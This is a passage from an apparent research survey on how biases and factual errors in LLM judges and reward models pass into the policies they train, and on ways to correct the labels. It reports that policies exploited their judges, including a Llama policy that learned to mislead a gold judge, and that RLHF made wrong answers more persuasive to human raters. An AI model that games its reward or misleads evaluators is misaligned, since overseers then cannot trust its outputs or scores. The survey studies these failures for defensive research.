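
Dropping more than two thirds of the data helped, which suggests that the judge was unsure about many of the harmful labels. But confident labels aren't always reliable. One judge was 0.9999 confident in its choice between two responses about avoiding taxes, though neither clearly answered the user. Selecting confident labels would keep any error that comes from a strong, consistent preference.

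Afzali and colleagues also directly observed a judge's bias passing to the policy. They trained judges on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, had each judge label the same balanced set of pairs, and trained a policy on each set of labels. The only planned difference was the judges' training data. When 80% of that data concerned harmlessness, the policy scored 2.2 points higher on harmlessness and 4.1 points lower on helpfulness than with a balanced judge. When 80% concerned helpfulness, it scored 3.5 points higher on helpfulness and 4.9 points lower on harmlessness.

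### High agreement on fixed texts, falling scores in training

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale reported a much less favorable result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores.

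After this training, the small judges agreed closely with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 test examples. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When the 14-billion-parameter judge gave scores without reasoning first, its alpha rose from 41.7 before the training to 87.8 afterwards.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running GRPO for up to 1,200 steps while the judges scored the policies' new answers. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. But for every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge, the gold judge's scores had fallen from their peak by the end of training. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

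Several changes failed to solve the problem. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge and KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1, the gold scores fell in every run. Giving this judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still exploited it. Comparing answers in pairs can prevent a plateau like the one with "Certainly". Here, a judge that did so agreed with the gold judge on 90% of test pairs, but its policy declined in the same way.

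These results resemble the overoptimization in the 2022 study, although these judges were much more capable. Their close agreement with the gold judge on fixed texts did not predict these results.

### When the policy misleads the gold judge

The Meta and Yale researchers also trained judges that reason in writing before giving a score. These judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Gold scores for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores still fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

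The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to mislead the evaluator instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers found this by reading roughly 100 of its answers, all of which used the same strategy. Its rising scores alone would have looked like a success. The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score, and the gold judge still failed to detect the strategy after the researchers added warnings about it.

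GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, made the same mistake. It judges Arena-Hard by comparing a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower on this benchmark, so the result also depends on the starting model.

The result depended on how the judge had learned to reason. The researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without the gold judge's reasoning. Its agreement score with the gold judge on fixed texts was 85.1, close to the 85.9 of the judge trained on that reasoning. But the gold scores of policies trained with the new judge fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have given the first small judge some of the same weaknesses, so that both overrated the same kinds of answers.

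This weakens the whole design, because the gap between two judges reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose an answer has true quality $q$, the small judge overrates it by $s$ and the gold judge overrates it by $g$. Then

$$(q+s) - (q+g) = s - g$$

If the true quality falls by 2 points while both judges start to overrate the answers by 5, both scores rise by 3 and the gap between them stays at zero. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that the policy is improving, although a falling one is good evidence that it is exploiting the judge that trains it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton named this as the main limitation of their study, in which they could not detect differences between the gold model's labels and what people want.

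A stronger evaluator can also have faults that are easy to exploit. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions, using gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge from the Meta and Yale study, to score its answers against a rubric. After training, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4%. The researchers also used four other training judges with the same rubrics. For the three whose answer lengths they report, between 16% and 76% of answers reached the limit. If gpt-oss-120b also favors length when it serves as the gold judge, it will give a wordy policy too much credit.

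When the test allowed much longer responses, policies trained with any of the five judges scored higher than the untrained model, so longer answers were not necessarily worse overall. GPT-4o mini graded that test and was also one of the five training judges, so these scores could reflect shared preferences too.

### Why the two results differ

Tao and Li got a favorable result when they asked whether a small judge's labels train as good a policy as human labels do, and the Meta and Yale researchers got an unfavorable one when they asked whether a policy keeps improving as it trains against a small judge. Both results can be right, because a policy trained on human labels can also acquire faults, such as the wordiness that Park and colleagues found.

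The biggest difference in method is that Tao and Li's judge labeled a fixed set of answer pairs, while the Qwen3 judges graded whatever the policy wrote. Afzali and colleagues compared the two approaches using a judge with 0.5 billion parameters and a policy with 3 billion. When the judge labeled new answers during training, the policy beat its starting model on 55.1% of dialogue prompts and 46.2% of summaries. When the judge labeled fixed pairs, the policy won on 61.3% and 56.6% according to one table in the paper, but 73.3% and 62.7% according to another. The size of the gap is uncertain, but the fixed pairs produced a better policy by either set of figures.

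Afzali and colleagues explain that the judge was trained on fixed human-labeled pairs, and the policy's new answers differed from the answers in those pairs. A different 0.5-billion-parameter reward model did much better in the same live setup, reaching 85.3% on dialogues and 66.9% on summaries. A small judge can therefore grade live answers well, at least by the strong reward model's standard. The comparison does not show whether the second judge was more reliable or only scored answers more like the evaluator did.

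Training on fixed preference pairs does not remove the risk of overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, following the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

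Training length may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Tao and Li trained their policies for one pass through the data with DPO and $\beta = 0.1$, updating only a small set of added parameters. They also tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5, and the gold score was highest at the low end, where the policy is freer to move away from its starting point. Their policies had apparently not yet moved far enough for the gold score to fall. In the Meta and Yale study, training continued well past the peak in gold score, usually without a KL penalty. The small judges in that study would have looked more successful if the researchers had stopped training at the peak.

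But more training on fixed pairs does not always cause a decline. Afzali and colleagues made five passes through their data, and most of the resulting policies still beat their starting models. How far a policy moves also depends on the learning rate and $\beta$, so the number of passes alone is a poor measure of it.

The choice of evaluator probably doesn't explain the falling scores. The Qwen3 judges had learned from the gold judge, which should have kept their scores close to its scores, but the two sets still diverged. The choice matters more for Tao and Li's favorable result, because their graders were reward models and GPT-4, and no people compared the finished policies' answers. If those graders share the small judge's preferences, the policy trained on that judge's labels may be worse than its scores suggest.

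## Factual misjudgments and plausible falsehoods

A judge can detect from the text alone that an answer is long or full of headings, but it needs knowledge that isn't in the text to detect a wrong date, and small models have less of that knowledge than large ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers about the capital of Australia. One names Sydney and calls it the country's "largest and most iconic city", and the other is just "Canberra". A judge that has learned the capital will choose the short answer. Without that knowledge, it can compare only the wording, and the false answer is fuller and sounds more confident.

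Judges make these errors mostly on difficult and unfamiliar material. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that worked without an answer key and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of its problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The same judge caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A small judge grading a more capable policy is in the same position as this judge was with the stronger model.

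To exploit such errors, a policy has to predict which falsehoods the judge will accept. It can learn the manner that usually gets a falsehood accepted without learning anything about individual facts. It also helps that the policy learned from much the same text as the judge, so the two probably share some misconceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

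### How often judges accept wrong answers

The clearest figures come from mathematics, where researchers can check a judge's verdicts against known answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.90.

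Some small judges lean toward rejection. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a policy's natural mistakes.

Some large judges are easy to fool with text that makes no claim. Single symbols and stock phrases that introduce a solution raised acceptance of wrong answers to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. All three are older models, but the first two are much larger than most small judges.

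Outside mathematics, a weak judge that decided whether answers met written criteria produced 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives in medicine, and 19.8% and 4.4% in science, measured against a panel of leading models. It erred mostly by giving undeserved credit. Among the medical criteria that the policy newly got credit for, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In an experiment on writing programs, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

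The most direct test of this weakness would have a judge choose between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. Mukherjee and Sitaram's audit used similar pairs, in which the better-looking answer was the worse one, but its main results combine small and large judges.

A model may fail to use relevant facts even when it can recall them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote biographies that each fit two similar scientists, then added to each a fact that ruled out one of the two. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families then chose between the two names. Across eight configurations they chose wrongly 2.5–37.2% of the time, and in many of these cases the model answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. A judge comparing two answers faces a similar choice, though the study did not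 audit judges.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, traced this kind of error from the reward model to the policy's hallucinations, or plausible false statements. They first tested how a reward model grades answers it lacks the knowledge to judge. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict whether answers were correct, varying only the examples on unfamiliar questions. Those examples were all correct answers in one version and all wrong answers in the other. On new unfamiliar questions, the first reward model's predictions moved toward 1 (correct) and the second's toward 0, whether or not the answers were right.

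They then trained policies to write biographies and summaries of book and film plots. An automatic fact-checker, FActScore, counted the true and false facts in each text, and the reward was +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The fact-checker was too slow to grade every answer during reinforcement learning, so the researchers used it to label examples for two reward models, both built on Llama 2 7B.

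The *standard* reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5. Such answers can contain true details that Llama 2 cannot verify, and because the answers have high scores, a reward model trained on them learns that unfamiliar detail usually earns a high score. The *conservative* reward model learned from Llama 2's own answers. On topics unfamiliar to Llama 2, those answers were mostly wrong and had low scores, so this reward model learned to score unfamiliar material low. When both graded answers from the starting policy, the standard model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar topics and the conservative model did not.

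| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Then PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two policies trained with PPO stated about the same number of true facts, so the higher percentages mean that the conservative reward model led to fewer false ones, by roughly a third in biographies and 70% in plot summaries. The standard reward model also improved on imitation alone, but its errors prevented much of the possible gain.

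The reward formula helps explain the difference. If the reward model recognizes every false fact, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. If it mistakes half of all false facts for true ones, the threshold drops to 20%, so a policy trained on that reward can earn more by adding details that are probably wrong.

The policy trained with the conservative reward model instead gave vaguer answers when it lacked knowledge. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only by imitation made up a story about a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is correct about the puppets but not the format.

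Besides being more cautious than the other reward model, the conservative one had trained on texts much like those it would grade, which would help any reward model. Both reward models were also as large as the policy, so the experiment did not test a small judge grading a larger model. More topics would be unfamiliar to a small judge than to its policy. If the judge were conservative about all of them, it would probably also penalize true statements that the policy had good reason to make.

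### Training on a model's own wrong answers

Researchers can imitate a judge that shares a misconception with the policy by replacing correct answers in an answer key with wrong ones that the policy tends to give. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 12,769 mathematics problems whose keys contained only wrong answers that the model had generated.

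Training on wrong answer keys instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 (8.6 in the paper's appendix), 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in a box worked at least as well as rewarding it for matching wrong answers.

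The policy earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer keys than from the correct ones, because it already tended to write those wrong answers. It also reasoned less, averaging 932 tokens per response on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys. It still beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems when both had several attempts. Training had made it more consistent but less able to find an alternative when its usual answer was wrong.

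The index $J$ explains why such errors are harmful. If the key for a question is wrong, every correct response fails, so the false-negative rate is 1 and

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - 1 = -\mathrm{FPR}$$

If the policy sometimes writes the wrong answer in the key, $J$ is negative for that question and training pushes the policy toward that answer. If the policy never writes it, $J$ is zero and the question provides no training signal. A judge can therefore have a positive $J$ overall but a negative $J$ on topics where it is misinformed.

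Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the correct answers, either with text the model would almost never write or with wrong answers it had just produced. Before training, the model's average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8.

| Share of wrong answers in the key | Text the model almost never writes | The model's own wrong answers |
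|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of the keys were replaced with text the model never wrote, the remaining 80 correct answers were enough to raise its score by 11 points. When the same number were replaced with believable wrong answers, the model ended below its starting point. At 50%, the gap between the two kinds of error was small.

Zhu and Kang found the opposite order. When they replaced every answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the policy fell 6.7–27.8 points below the untrained model, far worse than with the model's own wrong answers. The two studies define a random wrong answer differently, which may explain the conflict. If one of 16 responses to a problem matches the random number by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, which strongly pushes the policy toward whatever that response contained. Zhu and Kang's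 policy also had no correct answers to counteract those pushes, while Yang and colleagues' policy always had at least 80.

Believable errors harm some models more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most frequent wrong one. Qwen models tolerated this for up to 70% of mathematics and science questions, but Llama's results on mathematics worsened once half the answers were wrong. Llama's training reward rose about equally fast however many answers were wrong, which suggests it was memorizing the answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to what they had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

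A policy can also improve for a while on questions whose answer keys are wrong. When half of Yang and colleagues' keys were wrong, accuracy on the affected questions at first rose along with accuracy on the others, because what the policy learned from correct keys carried over. Later, accuracy on the affected questions fell behind. Students trained by weaker teachers similarly correct their teachers' errors early in training and copy them later.

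### Were the wrong labels really wrong?

Zhu and Kang were responding to a 2025 result from Shao and colleagues, who reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored within 5 points as high on MATH-500 when trained entirely on wrong answers as when trained on correct ones. If this were generally true, a judge's factual errors would hardly matter.

Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid solutions, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognize the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with those lists, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data, and training on the rest produced the 9.0-point loss.

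The correct answers hidden in the data can therefore explain perhaps 4 points of the difference, though this estimate is imprecise because it compares gaps from two separate studies. Part of the original finding still holds, since even the cleaned set of wrong answers improved the model's first attempts, apparently by teaching it the expected format.

Qwen may have seen many of the test problems during pretraining, which raises a separate doubt about the results. *Reasoning or Memorization? Unreliable Results of Reinforcement Learning Due to Data Contamination* (2025) avoided this problem by generating new arithmetic problems. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random and incorrect rewards produced little or unstable improvement, and inverted rewards made its accuracy collapse.

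Wrong answers from people do comparable damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7–12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### When preference labels favor the false answer

Chaduvula and colleagues looked for the same problem in preference training. They used GPT-4o mini to label each response in Skywork, the preference dataset in which Bharadwaj and colleagues had found a slight bias toward jargon, as factual or hallucinated. A pair is harmful when the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual.

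Their method, factuality-aware DPO, flips the label on every such pair and leaves all other labels alone. If both responses are factual, or both are hallucinated, the original preference stands. The method also changes the loss for pairs in which only the preferred response is factual:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h)\big]$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra margin. The researchers used $\lambda = 100$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that would give such a pair about twice the gradient weight it has in standard DPO at the start of training, and the weight would hardly fall as the policy learned to prefer the factual response.

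To have enough pairs of each kind, the researchers also asked a language model to insert believable errors into factual responses. The final dataset contained 45,000 pairs. The table gives the share of each trained model's responses that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
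| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models less factual. The two that improved had started with the highest rates. Factuality-aware DPO did better than standard DPO for every model, although it still left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. Chaduvula and colleagues report that flipping labels helped even without the extra margin.

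GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o mini accepts. Qwen2.5-14B also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where its accuracy in choosing the one true answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. This gives some reassurance because TruthfulQA has fixed reference answers.

AI judges can't account for all of the increases under standard DPO, because Skywork's labels come from both people and models. People also sometimes prefer confident falsehoods, and Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the problem to this preference.

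### Errors that people find harder to catch

Training can make false answers more convincing as well as more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after RLHF on reading questions and programming problems, tasks where software can determine the correct answer. People recruited through universities and the freelancing site Upwork then judged whether the model's answers were correct.

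After training, human approval rose more than accuracy did, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The researchers measured that acceptance only on questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The wrong answers themselves must have become more persuasive.

This study shows that optimizing for approval can make mistakes harder to detect, even for people with relevant expertise. Its judges were human, so it does not show an AI judge's errors passing to a policy. The Meta and Yale study has a similar case with an AI judge, in which a Llama policy learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b. In both cases, asking a second evaluator, which is the usual remedy, works less well after training than before.

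### False statements that need no mistaken judge

Language models would state falsehoods even if every preference label were correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining alone produces errors, even when the training text is error-free. They argue that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A model cannot tell them apart when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

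Scoring adds to the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kang and colleagues found that such a rule also encourages guessing when used in training. Their policy guessed on unfamiliar questions when admitting ignorance scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, but admitted ignorance when doing so scored 0. Under the first rule, a policy learns to bluff even if the judge grades every answer correctly.

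Training for reasoning may have a similar effect. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared released models with and without this training and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. They attribute this to rewards based only on the final answer, which do not penalize false intermediate steps. But several of the reasoning models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

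Hu, Tong and colleagues propose another cause, which is that associations very common in pretraining text can override a fact in the question. For example, a model may connect relativity with Einstein even though the question rules him out.

### How much to attribute to the judge

Most of the false statements in these experiments were there before the judge's labels had any effect. In Kang and colleagues' study, 53% of the claims in biographies were false before reinforcement learning began, and the flawed reward model lowered that to 47%. In the five models that standard DPO made less factual, the hallucination rate before DPO was already 69–90% of the final rate. Developers had already instruction-tuned those five models, possibly using preference labels from AI judges, so pretraining cannot account for all of the earlier hallucinations.

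Better labels can also remove falsehoods that bad labels did not cause. Factuality-aware DPO reduced Qwen2.5-14B's falsehood rate from 7.2% to 0.8%, well below its starting rate. A fair measure of the judge's contribution therefore compares training on its labels with training on correct ones. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the difference was at least 11 percentage points for biographies and 26 for plot summaries, if we treat the conservative reward model as the better standard.

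Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO have all reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Even a small judge may recognize these errors because they are widely discussed. Obscure details are harder, because the judge may be unable to distinguish correct ones from invented ones.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to suggest that falsehoods could persist even when the judge favors the truth on average. Suppose a reward model approves 80% of truthful answers and 60% of fluent false ones. A learner that treats fluency and accuracy as separate qualities will choose truthful answers, but one that cannot separate them may settle on either kind of answer, depending on where it starts. The paper assumes that the learner confuses the two qualities, though, and methods such as GRPO need not behave this way because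 they compare rewards directly.

No study in this literature appears to trace a specific false belief from a judge's labels into a policy. The closest experiments used wrong answer keys, but their most believable wrong answers came from the policy itself, so training strengthened errors it already made. A direct test would use a claim that the judge gets wrong and the policy usually gets right. Researchers would train one policy on the judge's labels and another on the same labels, corrected only for that claim, then ask both about the claim in new contexts.

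Such a transfer would probably be rare in ordinary preference data. If the starting policy states the false version in 1% of its answers, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain it, and few prompts in a general dataset concern any one fact. But confident detail can appear in an answer to almost any prompt, so a judge that cannot check dates is more likely to teach a policy to give precise dates than to give a particular wrong date.

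## Correcting the labels

Chaduvula and colleagues needed another model to identify false answers so that they could flip the labels that favored them. Biases toward a position, a length or a format are easier to correct, because a program can shuffle answers, count words or search for markdown without knowing which answer is better. Developers can make these corrections before they train the policy. Most studies measure the effect on the judge or the reward model, and only a few also train a policy.

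### Averaging over both orders

Shuffling the order of the answers requires no extra judgments and stops position bias from favoring whichever model a script lists first, but it leaves the margin between better and worse answers too small. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it can restore the margin if the developer averages the right quantity.

In the earlier example, answer A's true reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, and the judge adds 2 to the reward of whichever answer comes first.

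| | A shown first | A shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds that A wins | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability that A wins | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Log-odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73, exactly what an unbiased judge would give. The position bonus $p$ adds to the true gap $d$ in one order and subtracts from it in the other, so it cancels:

$$\frac{(d+p)+(d-p)}{2} = d$$

Averaging probabilities doesn't cancel the bonus in this way, because the logistic curve flattens near 1. The bonus raises A's probability by 0.22 when A comes first and lowers it by 0.46 when A comes second. Both averages still favor A, so the choice between them makes no difference to standard DPO, which uses only the verdict. The choice does matter for graded labels and for live judges whose probabilities serve as the reward.

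*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same cancellation works for longer lists if every option appears once in every position. It also reports that real position effects are only partly additive. When eleven models sorted texts into 20 categories, reversing the list changed about 33% of their answers. After averaging log-probabilities over 20 orders, reversal still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on another, though it would have changed none if the bias were purely additive. Averaging raised accuracy on these tasks by 7.2 and 5.9 points. On a task with two options, averaging over both orders necessarily removed all dependence on order, but it did not reliably improve accuracy.

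When a judge scores one answer against a rubric, a few random orderings of the rubric's score descriptions are enough. Xu and colleagues found that reordering these descriptions can change which answer ranks first, and that ten random orderings did about as well as ten balanced ones. Judges that benefited got about two thirds of the improvement from three orderings and 85% from five. Compared with repeating the usual order ten times, balanced orderings raised the correlation with people's scores by about 0.08 for the strongly biased GPT-OSS-20B and by about 0.02 for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B.

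The order of the answers has a larger effect when a judge ranks a whole list and the developer keeps the best and worst as a preference pair. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) measured how often two orderings of the same list produced different pairs. An unmodified 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge produced different pairs 76–93% of the time, depending on the collection of answers. Training the judge on a single order barely helped. The most stable judge the researchers trained still produced different pairs 36–82% of the time. A different pair is not always worse, since several answers in a list may be about equally good.

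### Dropping pairs on which the two orders disagree

Some developers keep a pair of answers only if the judge picks the same one in both orders. The labels they discard carry little information, according to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. The judges were right 60–69% of the time when swapping the answers didn't change their verdict. When it did, their first choice was right 47–51% of the time, about the same as chance.

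Dropping these pairs also improves the labels only modestly. If a fifth of the verdicts flip and the rest are 65% accurate, dropping the flipped ones raises the labels' accuracy from 62% to 65%. The remaining errors are those the judge makes in both orders, such as errors caused by a consistent preference for length.

In theory, the filter can even strengthen a length bias. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to the first answer's score and 0.4 to the longer answer's. It then picks the same answer in both orders only if that answer leads by more than 2 points on quality and length combined. If the longer answer is better by 1.8, the length bonus raises its lead to 2.2 and the filter keeps the pair. If the shorter answer is better by 1.8, the length bonus reduces its lead to 1.4 and the filter drops the pair. The longer answer therefore wins every surviving pair with this quality gap, even if the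 shorter answer was better in half of the original pairs.

Soumik's tests of five large judges are consistent with this prediction. Calling a tie whenever a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed raised agreement with people by 0.7–4.7 points on MT-Bench. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the same rule lowered agreement by 1.5–11.1 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A developer who drops ties would lose those pairs, from which a policy could learn to disregard appearances. A better judging prompt reduces the loss. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason step by step and score each answer against a rubric, its ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%.

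*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small study, trained Qwen3-0.6B on pairs filtered in this way to make it write more like people speak. The model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and a judge compared pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters. The judge picked the same answer in both orders for 307 of 382 pairs. After DPO on 89 of these, the model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons on new prompts and lost 2. Its repetition rate fell from 0.114 to zero, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. The model clearly learned something from the filtered labels, but this result does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the length limit or of the judge.

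### Matching the lengths of the two answers

A length limit like the one in that study weakens verbosity bias by leaving little difference in length between the answers. Suppose a judge's bonus for length grows steadily with each added word, and it picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when they differ by 100 words. If they differ by 100 characters, or about 17 words, it picks the longer one only 52% of the time. The limit also discards data, including pairs in which the longer answer won because it was more complete.

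*Olmo 3* (2025) applied length control to a full-scale model. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged. The figure was 564 tokens for pairs labeled by model size, so the judge was not the only source of the gap. Length control made the policy's answers much shorter on average, with some loss of performance. Later reinforcement learning progressed more reliably when it started from the length-controlled policy.

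Matching the lengths of paired responses does not always keep answers short. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on pairs of comparable length to make a model's responses more varied, but the trained policies still wrote longer responses than before. The researchers suspect that their data contained too many pairs in which both responses were long. Under the formula for the labels' tilt, an excess of long pairs would not lengthen responses, because the tilt depends only on the gap in length within each pair. Small gaps may have remained, or the preferred responses may have had another property that tends to lengthen answers, such as more detail.

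### Deleting formatted answers

The simplest way to correct a formatting bias is to remove every pair in which either answer uses the format. Zhang and colleagues, who had planted preferences for bold type and lists, tried this on preference data from UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on all the data chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With those pairs removed, the shares fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, close to the 50% of an unbiased model.

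Deletion removed 57% of the pairs, however, and the new reward model was less accurate on all four parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset.

The repair may also be incomplete. In the experiments with planted pairs, training with a reward model built on similarly cleaned data still increased a policy's use of bold type and lists. Once formatted answers are removed, the data has no examples from which a reward model could learn that a bold heading adds no value.

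### Adding pairs in which the padded answer loses

*Counterfactual data augmentation* supplies that missing evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs from the Skywork preference data in which neither answer had the property they wanted to correct for, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the property, and the preferred answer remained the winner. To keep the data from becoming too artificial, the researchers mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and then retrained their reward models on the mixture.

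The retrained models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average skew difference, the gap between how often the models chose the version with the property and how often people did, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

After the repair, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favored lists or sycophancy more than people did before the repair, so training them to score these properties lower made them agree with people less often.

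This overcorrection happens because the property appears in the losing answer of every added pair, which teaches a reward model to penalize it. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of otherwise equal answers differ in jargon, and the answer with jargon wins 544 of them, the rate in the Skywork data. Adding 88 pairs in which it loses would balance the labels. Adding 500 would reduce its share of wins to 36%, and the reward model would treat jargon as a defect. In practice, removing the preference for jargon would take more than 88 pairs, because the answer that GPT-4o rewrote was already the worse one, and its lower quality explains part of each loss.

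All of these measurements are on reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy to see whether it would use less jargon.

### Telling the judge to ignore a bias

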